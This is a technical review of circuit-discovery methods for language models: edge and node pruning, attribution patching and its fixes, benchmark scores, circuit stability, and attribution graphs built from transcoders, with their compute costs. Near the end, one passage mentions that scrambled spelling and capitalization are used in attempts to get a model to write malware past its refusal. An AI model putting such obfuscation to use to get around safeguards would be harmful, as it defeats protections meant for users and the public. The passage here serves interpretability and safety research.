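| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 33.4 GB |
| DiscoGP | 49 minutes | 17.6 GB |

The time reported for Edge Pruning matches, to the second, the time Bhaskar and colleagues had published, so the comparison may mix times from different hardware. Node pruning uses less memory because it doesn't have to store every component's output separately. It also ran on Llama 3.1 8B with a single 40 GB GPU. It keeps two copies of the model in memory, which take up 32 GB at 16-bit precision. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the copies alone would need about 280 GB.

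On IOI, node pruning removed half of GPT-2's MLP layers, while Edge Pruning kept every MLP. Node pruning cut between 60% and 74% of all MLP neurons, including those in the removed layers. Its smaller circuit chose the right name about as often (96% compared with 95%) but reproduced the model's other probabilities less well, with a KL divergence of 0.47 instead of 0.17. Haider and colleagues note that their circuits don't show which of the remaining components exchange information. A second round of pruning can remove some of the edges between them, and needs little extra memory because most components are already gone.

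It is not yet clear which method of learning masks is best. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) says that optimisation-based methods tend to beat heuristic searches and that DiscoGP has the best reported results. In tests by Haider and colleagues, DiscoGP had a KL divergence of 6.7 on IOI, despite 93% accuracy. DiscoGP replaces removed parts with zeros instead of corrupted activations, so the two results are hard to compare.

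IBCircuit, another recent method, learns masks from clean prompts alone, so it doesn't require writing prompt pairs. In the comparison by Seth and colleagues, it took 63 seconds on GPT-2 small but recovered only a third of the known IOI heads. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested using a fast approximation first and Edge Pruning afterwards, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) proposes combining the two approaches.

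### Why a small circuit may not be the smallest

Each edge can be in or out of a circuit, so a graph with E edges has 2ᴱ possible circuits. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges, so its number of possible circuits has 9,911 digits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B and calls finding the best subset of them intractable. It instead uses a "soft circuit", which scores each edge's individual importance but doesn't decide which edges belong together.

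ACDC avoids the exponential search by being greedy: it decides on one edge at a time and never goes back. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a small logic circuit to show what such a search can miss. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Its output is 1 when an odd number of parts are 1. The output always equals b:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
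| 1 | b |
| 2 and 3 | a |
| 4 and 5 | 1 if a and b differ, otherwise 0 |
| 6 | always 0 |

Part 1 alone would be enough, since parts 2 and 3 cancel each other out, as do parts 4 and 5. But a greedy search removes only part 6 and stops with five parts, because removing any other single part changes the output.

Repeating the search until no single element can be removed without breaking the circuit doesn't help in this example. Hadad and colleagues show that the number of tests this takes can also grow with the square of the number of elements, up to about a billion for the edges of GPT-2 small. A binary search needs only around 15 tests, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one element it cannot do without. None of these searches guarantees finding the smallest circuit.

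Greedy search also handles redundancy badly. If either of two edges is enough to preserve the model's behavior, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. The circuit therefore depends on the testing order and omits the redundant edge.

Edge Pruning adjusts all its masks together, so it can remove several edges in the same step, including pairs that cancel out. But gradient descent can still settle on a circuit that isn't the smallest. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small from 12 random starts for each of three tasks. For each task, the circuits were similar in size and faithfulness, but two circuits typically had an overlap of 0.5 to 0.7, measured as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about two-thirds to four-fifths of their edges. An edge's absence from one of these circuits is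 therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

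## Attribution patching and other gradient approximations

Activation patching measures each component's effect by rerunning the model, so the computation it needs grows with the number of components. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects at once from gradients. It can miss important components, and much of the later research is about correcting this with little extra computation.

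### Three passes for every component

Imagine moving one component's activation gradually from its value on the clean prompt, a, to its value on the corrupted prompt, a′. The output f then follows some curve. Activation patching measures the output at both ends of the curve. Attribution patching takes the slope at the clean end and assumes that the curve is a straight line. The Taylor expansion of f around a is

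$$f(a') = f(a) + (a'-a)\cdot\nabla f(a) + \text{terms in higher powers of } (a'-a).$$

Dropping the higher terms and subtracting f(a) gives the estimated effect of component c:

$$\hat I(c)=(a'-a)\cdot\nabla f(a).$$

If a head's activation changes from (3, 1) to (1, 2) and the gradient is (1, −0.3), the estimate is −2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.3) = −2.3.

The calculation takes one forward pass each on the corrupted and clean prompts, and one backward pass from the clean output. A single backward pass is enough because it computes the gradient of every activation between the output and the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that the remaining step is one line of code.

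Scoring all 2.7 billion neuron components of Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt therefore takes about a second on the H100 used in earlier estimates, compared with about 25 years for the exhaustive sweep. However, it uses more memory because the backward pass needs the stored activations.

The straight-line assumption works best for small components. Replacing a whole layer's output is a larger change, so the true effect can deviate more from a straight line. Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching for whole layers, and a sweep over Chinchilla's 160 attention and MLP layers takes only 48 seconds.

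### From components to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). Since a component's input is the sum of earlier outputs, corrupting only the edge from u to v changes v's input by the change in u's output, and the score is

$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\nabla_v f,$$

where z_u and z′_u are u's clean and corrupted outputs and ∇_v f is the gradient with respect to v's input. All edges out of u share the first factor and all edges into v share the second, so the same three passes cover every edge.

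The arithmetic after the passes still grows with the number of edges, because each edge needs its own multiplication at every token. For the 70-billion-parameter model with 40 million edges, this takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations, equivalent to nearly five forward passes. The whole calculation takes two to three seconds, while testing each edge separately would take over four months.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks with manually found circuits. EAP recovered the known circuits better on two tasks and worse on the third. Its scores for individual edges were much less accurate than these results suggest. On the Python documentation task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large. Inaccurate scores can still give a useful ranking if most of the important edges are near the top. The results improved further when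 the researchers ran ACDC on only the edges that EAP had kept.

### When the slope is flat

Gradients are most misleading when the clean activation lies on a flat part of the curve. Attention often causes this problem. A head uses softmax to convert its scores for earlier tokens into weights that sum to 1. When one token's score is far above the others, its weight stays close to 1 even if the score changes somewhat.

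Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens, and on the clean input the score for "John" is 8 higher than the other token's. The weight on "John" is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁸) = 0.9997. The corrupted query changes the difference to −2 and the weight to 0.12. If the output is four times the weight, patching in the corrupted query lowers the output by 3.52. Attribution patching multiplies the change in the score difference, 10, by the output's slope at the clean input, 0.00134, so it predicts a drop of only 0.013, about 260 times too small.

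AtP*, Kramár and colleagues' improved method, recomputes the softmax. For each query and key, it calculates the attention weights that the corrupted value would produce, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, it gives the correct drop of 3.52 because the output is a linear function of the weight. Keys are harder to handle than queries because changing one key affects the attention of every later token. Calculating this directly for all keys takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but a shortcut reduces this to the square. The full correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

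Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, solve the problem by measuring the slope at several points. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in m steps and averages the gradients:

$$(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v f\!\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right),$$

where x and x′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. They use m = 5. If the blending moves the head's score difference through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average slope in the example is 0.30 and the predicted drop is 3.0. That is still 15% too small, but no longer negligible.

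EAP-IG takes five forward and five backward passes, plus a forward pass on the corrupted prompt, or 11 in total. It can also use gradients of the KL divergence from the original model, which EAP cannot because the divergence is at its minimum on the unmodified clean prompt and every gradient there is zero. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that researchers usually judge circuits by KL divergence, so a method that can use it optimises the quantity they later measure.

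Another version of EAP-IG blends the activations inside the model instead of the embeddings. It has to treat each layer separately, so the number of passes is also proportional to the number of layers. With 80 layers and five steps, it takes about 800 passes.

### When two effects cancel out

A component can affect the output directly and also through later components. If the two effects have opposite signs, a modest error in estimating one of them can make the component appear to have little or no effect. Suppose patching a component changes the output by −2.0 directly and by +1.6 through a later layer, for a total of −0.4. If the gradient approximation overestimates the indirect effect by 25%, the estimated total is zero.

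GradDrop, the other fix in AtP*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero. It then adds the absolute values of the estimates and divides by L − 1, where L is the number of layers. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of −2.0, while all the other estimates are zero. In a 12-layer model, the component's score is 2.0/11 ≈ 0.18. This is less than half its true effect, but may be high enough to select the component for further testing.

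GradDrop takes L extra backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. The table covers one pair of 1,024-token prompts on the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers. The times for edges include the multiplications done after the passes.

| Method | What it scores | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive sweep | neurons | 2.7 billion | 25 years |
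| Attribution patching | components | 3 | 1 second |
| With recomputed softmax | components | under 5 | under 2 seconds |
| AtP* | components | under 85 | under 26 seconds |
| EAP | edges | 3 | 2 seconds |
| EAP-IG, five steps | edges | 11 | 5 seconds |
| EAP-IG on activations | edges | about 800 | 4 minutes |

### Patching the top candidates for real

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to patch first. They then measure each candidate's true effect in ranked order, using one forward pass per candidate. A component with an inflated score wastes one pass, but a component with a score near zero may never be tested. The two repairs therefore target false negatives.

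The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on three individual prompt pairs and two larger sets of prompts. One pair asked for the country of Barcelona or Beijing, another was an IOI pair, and the third came from random web text. For each method, the team counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects.

Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than the alternatives, which included patching components in random order, in blocks and in random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective on random text, so it doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. Recomputing the softmax removed most false negatives among attention components. GradDrop identified three neurons with large effects that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the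 total effect, which is strong evidence that indirect effects were cancelling much of the direct effect.

Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when the researcher averages over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP* for a single prompt pair, the softmax repair alone for attention components on many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons on many prompts. GradDrop adds relatively little time if verification follows. On the 70-billion-parameter model, GradDrop takes 24 seconds, while patching the top 1,024 candidates takes about five minutes.

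To check whether the ranking has missed anything, the team patches random subsets of the components outside the top candidates, so each run provides information about all of them. For every component, a statistical test compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If the averages are close and there are enough runs, the test can rule out an effect larger than a threshold θ. The final bound is the smallest θ for which the test can rule out larger effects for all the remaining components at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

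The bound relies on the effects within a subset being roughly additive. It can be too optimistic if a component matters in the intact model but has no effect once some other components are patched. More runs tighten the bound, and over many prompts the test takes much less compute than verifying 1,024 candidates on each prompt.

### Relevance propagation

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) improves the backward pass without adding any passes, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining neural networks. It treats some nonlinear quantities as constants during the backward pass, such as the factor by which a layer rescales its input. Where the model multiplies two activations, RelP gives each half the credit. For a product xy, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives xy twice, so halving makes the two shares add up to xy.

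The team compared the estimates with real patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match. AtP is plain attribution patching.

| Model | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
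| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

RelP greatly improves the MLP estimates in the GPT-2 models, where plain attribution patching was nearly useless. It is much less accurate on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models in the study. Because the study includes only one model of that size, it is unclear whether the cause is size or architecture.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used RelP on individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. On a task of matching a verb to a singular or plural subject, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. RelP needed one backward pass per prompt, while their integrated gradients baseline needed ten and usually gave worse circuits. They also report that RelP is the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

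Their version treats attention weights as constants, so no gradient reaches the queries and keys. It therefore assigns no credit to a neuron that matters only because it changes where a later head attends. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues let gradients flow through the attention weights, but the saturation problem remains. RelP could replace EAP-IG as the standard method if it performs well on more tasks, but Seth and colleagues still classify it as a research method in their software library.

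### What the benchmark scores measure

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares circuit methods on the same models and tasks. Each method ranks the edges or components of a model. The benchmark tests circuits of different sizes, from the top 0.1% of edges to all of them, and corrupts everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness is 0 if a circuit does no better than the fully corrupted model, and 1 if it scores the correct answer above the incorrect one by as much as the full model does. The main score, the circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between 1 and the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so lower is better.

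| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

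Real patching was the most accurate method on GPT-2 small but did badly on Qwen2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it may have suffered from being run on fewer examples because it was so slow. It also measures each edge separately, so it can't predict what happens when thousands are corrupted together. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) supports the second explanation. Its method accounts for interactions between components, and over twelve combinations of model and task it scored better overall than ranking components by their exact individual effects.

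Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is the best method on average, but its advantage in CMD is small. Across the eleven combinations of model and task in their results, CMD averages 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for EAP, which needs about a quarter as many passes. The activation version averages 0.095, although it takes by far the most computation.

CMD is also a poor measure of small circuits, which are the ones researchers hope to understand. Circuits with less than 2% of the edges cover only 2% of the range over which the benchmark measures the area. If every circuit below that size failed completely and every circuit from 5% upwards were perfect, CMD would be only about 0.035. Random rankings score about 0.75 because their circuits recover almost nothing even with half the edges.

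Tests of small circuits are less favourable. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges in GPT-2 small. On IOI, both EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, or about 3% of the total, while EAP-IG did much better. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CMD scores of 0.06 for EAP and 0.05 for EAP-IG on the same kind of task, so CMD barely reflects the difference.

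This may also help explain why EAP-IG did so badly in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which compared it with ACDC at the size of ACDC's circuits. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to be about as faithful. EAP-IG quickly discards most of a model, but finding the smallest possible circuit still requires a slower search afterwards.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes further improvements from a competition on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this left CMD at 0.03 but raised the benchmark's other score from 1.85 to 2.43. That score is higher when a circuit favours the correct answer more strongly. The full model would score 1, so the increase means that the circuits exaggerate the model's preference more. Another team removed edges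 whose scores changed sign between samples of the prompts. This matched or slightly improved on EAP-IG's CMD in most of the team's tests, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether EAP-IG finds the same circuit when the prompts change slightly. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. Circuits had an average overlap of 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.56 when they instead resampled the original prompts with replacement, by the measure used earlier for Edge Pruning. For two circuits of equal size, these values correspond to sharing 89% and 72% of their edges.

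Some of this variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, even the exact effect of an edge typically varied between prompts by about half its average. The EAP estimates varied by more than their average, so the approximation adds noise. Changing how the scores were combined and which activations replaced the originals also changed the circuit, reducing its overlap with a typical circuit to 0.09 on one task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct.

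The Llama circuits were tiny, with sizes between 3 and 33, so swapping a few edges changes the overlap considerably. On two of the three tasks, they also disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts or more, so their instability there is weak evidence about how stable working circuits are.

A task may also have no single circuit. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each of up to 3,000 IOI prompts, using one forward pass per prompt and no patching. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families, depending on which of the two names came first. In Pythia-160M they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma 2 2B neither factor separated them cleanly. Averaging over such different circuits may produce one that the model doesn't use on any prompt.

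### What stability adds to the bill

The more an edge's scores vary between prompts, the more prompts it takes to estimate their average reliably. Estimating the average effect to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 96 prompt pairs if the standard deviation is half the average, as it is for exact effects. It takes 384 if the standard deviation equals the average, which is a low estimate for EAP. On the 70-billion-parameter model, EAP on 384 pairs still takes only about 15 minutes, while real patching of all 40 million edges on 96 pairs would take more than 35 years. But averaging can't correct an error that goes in the same direction on every prompt, such as the error from saturated attention.

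Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest counting a circuit as stable if the average overlap is above 0.8. With 1,000 prompt pairs, EAP-IG takes about 80 minutes on the same model, so 100 complete repetitions would take more than five days. Most of this computation is avoidable because the resampled datasets contain the same prompts. A program can store the scores for each prompt, which would take up about 160 GB, and repeat only the averaging and the selection of edges. ACDC and Edge Pruning don't produce separate scores for each prompt, so they would have to repeat the whole search for each dataset.

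Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn repeated sampling into a guarantee. Their method deletes each prompt with probability p, runs a circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this many times. An edge enters the certified circuit if the algorithm selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, and the method certifies its exclusion if the algorithm leaves it out equally often. It makes no decision about the others. The decisions then provably stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

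$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

prompts, at a chosen level of statistical confidence.

With τ = 0.95, a guarantee against five changes requires p = 0.9, so each run uses only a tenth of the prompts. Even if every run selects a given edge, it takes 135 runs to establish with 99.9% confidence that its selection rate is above 95%. Together, these runs take 13.5 times as long as one run on the full dataset, or about 18 hours in the example with 1,000 prompt pairs. For EAP-IG, storing the scores would again avoid nearly all of this computation.

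On three tasks in GPT-2 small, certified EAP-IG circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. This suggests that many edges in ordinary circuits reflect the choice of prompts.

Guaranteeing the result against 50 changes with the same τ would leave only about 12 of the 1,000 prompts in each run, making the scores much noisier and leaving more edges undecided. Even that guarantee would not cover rewriting all 1,000 prompts in a different template, the kind of change that gave Pythia-160M a different circuit.

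## Attribution graphs and the cost of training replacement models

Attribution patching can score every neuron in a large model within seconds, but the scores don't show what any neuron represents. An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt using features that people can often name, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". These features usually come from a transcoder. Training the transcoder takes far more computation than building any single graph, which takes up to several thousand backward passes.

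### Replacing the MLP layers

A neuron in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A transcoder imitates the MLP with many more units, called features, and its training penalises having many of them active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to in the MLP's input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

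The features of a single-layer transcoder contribute only to the output of their own layer's MLP. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features also contribute to all later layers. It approximates the MLP output at layer ℓ as

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where a^ℓ′ lists the activations of the features in layer ℓ′, and the matrix W holds the decoder vectors that those features use for layer ℓ.

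Cross-layer transcoders produce simpler graphs than single-layer transcoders. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a single-layer transcoder produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1, and the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long instead of 3.7. But the single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the model itself works this way, the cross-layer graph omits part of its computation.

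### From a prompt to a graph

Once the transcoder exists, building a graph takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record its activations, its attention patterns and the factors by which its normalisation layers rescale their inputs.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus an error term, which is the difference between the true output and the transcoder's. The result, called the local replacement model, matches the original exactly on this prompt.
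3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The effect of one feature on another's input is now linear.
4. Pick a target, starting with the likely next tokens and moving on to the features. Run a backward pass from the target's input, which gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that target. Repeat for each target.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

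The nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top}\,J_{(c_s,\ell)\to(c_t,\ell_t)}\;W_{\text{enc},t}.$$

Here a_s is the activation of s, and the two W terms are the vector that s writes at layer ℓ and the encoder vector of t. The matrix J describes how the frozen attention layers and the residual stream carry a signal from position c_s at layer ℓ to position c_t at layer ℓ_t.

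Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and writes to two layers before a "say Austin" feature, and the products inside the sum are 0.3 and 0.2. The edge is 4 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 2. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so if a "capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error term 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 4. This response is linear once the attention patterns and normalisation factors are frozen, whereas attribution patching approximates a curved response with a straight line. Attribution graphs also don't need a corrupted prompt.

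To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues convert the edges into shares. They take the absolute values of all edges into a node and divide them by their sum. If A is the table of these shares, A² covers the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I.$$

By default, pruning an attribution graph keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

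A stricter threshold makes the graph easier to read but less complete. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from error terms, with more weight given to influential nodes. On a prompt about an invented acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. Reaching a score of 0.87 required 236 nodes.

### Why cross-layer transcoders are expensive to train

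In a model with L layers, a cross-layer transcoder needs L decoder vectors for each feature in the first layer, L − 1 for each feature in the second, and one for each feature in the last. The transcoder therefore has L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices, while a set of single-layer transcoders has L.

| Layers (L) | Decoder matrices, single-layer | Decoder matrices, cross-layer | Ratio |
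|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 171 | 9.5 |
| 32 | 32 | 528 | 16.5 |
| 80 | 80 | 3,240 | 40.5 |

Anthropic's 18-layer research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its cross-layer transcoder needs only 153 decoder matrices. Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders have the same number of encoder matrices.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, because it also computes the parameter gradients. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. Its cross-layer transcoder has two million features, each with one encoder vector and an average of 13.5 decoder vectors, which makes about 67 billion weights. Training it on a billion tokens should take 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁰ that Ameisen and colleagues estimate.

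*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library for training these transcoders and uses it to train one for Llama 3.2 1B. That transcoder has about 20 billion weights, roughly 16 times as many as the model itself. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a smaller one for GPT-2 small. In the table, the GPT-2 time is calculated from the rule of six operations per weight per token, the Llama time is the actual time, and the Gemma times are estimates by Ameisen and colleagues.

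| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.6 million | 100 million | about 1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 million | 300 million | 136 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

The transcoder for Gemma 2 9B takes 18 times as much computation to train as the one for Gemma 2 2B. It has 2.5 times as many features and trains on three times as many tokens, and each feature also needs more and longer decoder vectors.

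The estimates for Gemma assume that the chips run at half their peak speed, which may be optimistic. At that speed, the Llama run would have taken about 20 H100-hours instead of 136. If training for Gemma 2 9B were equally slow, it would take about 26,000 H100-hours. Data movement is one likely reason the Llama run was slow, since Ameisen and colleagues note that a cross-layer transcoder needs L times as much network bandwidth per chip as single-layer ones.

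Storage is another obstacle, because training needs the activations from every layer of the model. These took up about 20 TB for the Llama run. Draye and colleagues reduced this to about 4 TB by rounding the activations to 8 bits and compressing them, though the rounding introduced an error of 12.5%. They also divided the features among the GPUs, because the transcoder would not otherwise fit in memory.

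Most of the arithmetic is avoidable in principle. By a third of the way through the Llama run, fewer than 100 features were active per token, so nearly all the decoder multiplications were by zero. CLT-Forge can switch to looking up only the active features' decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues didn't use this shortcut, but estimate that it could cut computation by a factor of up to L/2.

Even without it, they found that cross-layer transcoders did as well as single-layer ones or better for the same training compute, because they needed fewer features. Single-layer transcoders are still popular because they are easier to train and use less memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used them for Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The transcoders for the largest model have 163,840 features in each of 40 layers, and about 67 billion weights in total.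 A cross-layer transcoder with as many features would have about 720 billion weights.

### Thousands of small backward passes

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. It runs one backward pass per target, so the computation depends on how many features the researcher traces back from. Hanna and Ameisen stop after the 7,500 most influential features, which they identify by re-estimating influence as the graph grows. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether code written by a language model is correct, sets the limit at 8,192 features.

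The limit of 7,500 features also saves memory. A table of edges among that many features has 56 million entries and takes up 225 MB at 32-bit precision, and doubling the number of features quadruples its size. With a hundred active features per token, a prompt of only 75 tokens reaches the limit.

Several thousand backward passes is on the same order as the number of masked inputs in SPEX and ProxySPEX, which used between 1,300 and 31,500 for 100 variables. But the passes for a graph take much less computation. They skip the MLPs, whose outputs are fixed, and the queries and keys, which only affect the frozen attention patterns. They go through only the part of attention that copies information, which has about a tenth of each layer's parameters in a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Each pass also covers only the layers before its target, or about half of them on average if the targets are spread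 evenly. By this estimate, 7,500 backward passes take about as much computation as 375 complete ones.

Batching speeds up both methods. *CodeCircuit* handles 64 targets at a time, which groups 8,192 backward passes into 128 batches, and SPEX can batch its masked inputs. Attribution graphs have an advantage in memory because all the backward passes use the same stored activations.

Current software builds attribution graphs much more slowly than the hardware theoretically allows. Hanna and Ameisen report that a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. At half an H100's peak speed, even 7,500 complete passes through the larger model would take about 13 seconds on a 30-token prompt. Loading transcoder weights probably accounts for some of the difference, since Hanna and colleagues keep the decoders on disk by default and load them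 when needed. At half of peak speed, SPEX's 31,488 passes would take about three minutes on a 100-token prompt. On short prompts, attribution graphs and SPEX therefore take similar amounts of time per explanation.

Keeping the decoders on disk lets the Qwen3 experiments run on a GPU with 40 GB of memory, although Hanna and Ameisen recommend 3 TB of disk space. On a GPU with 140 GB, the experiments take about a day. They were designed to look for signs that the models plan ahead. On a prompt ending "Someone who handles financial records is", the graph for the largest model contained features for "accountant" that made the model write "an" instead of "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off such features, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct.

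Training the transcoders for Gemma 2 9B took 3,844 H100-hours, enough to build about 230,000 graphs at a minute each. Many people can use published transcoders without repeating this training, and the Neuronpedia website lets people create graphs without their own hardware.

### How much of the model a graph captures

Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, which has 10 million features, and left out the error terms. The most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. Goodfire reports 59% for GPT-2 small. Replacing every MLP is a demanding test because an error in one layer changes the input to all later layers.

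The local replacement model always predicts the right token because of its error terms, so its accuracy doesn't show that the features are good. A more useful measure is the replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than to error terms. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with single-layer transcoders. Draye and colleagues report about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but scores for different models and prompts are not directly comparable.

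Larger models are harder to imitate. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model, with about 235 active per token instead of 88, but its reconstruction error was still nearly twice as high (21.7% compared with 11.5%).

Errors are most damaging on unusual text. When someone asked Haiku to write malware in a message with scrambled spelling and capitalization, the model refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write strange prompts.

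Even a transcoder with no error could compute the right outputs differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore switched off features in the original model and measured how other features changed. The graphs predicted the relative sizes of these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When the team made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over subsequent layers. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses about the model, but each hypothesis still needs to be tested separately.

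Lindsey and colleagues reported a success rate of about a quarter, so a researcher who can choose among prompts can expect to build about four graphs for each useful one. A researcher who needs to explain one particular output may be unable to, however much computation is available.

### The frozen attention patterns

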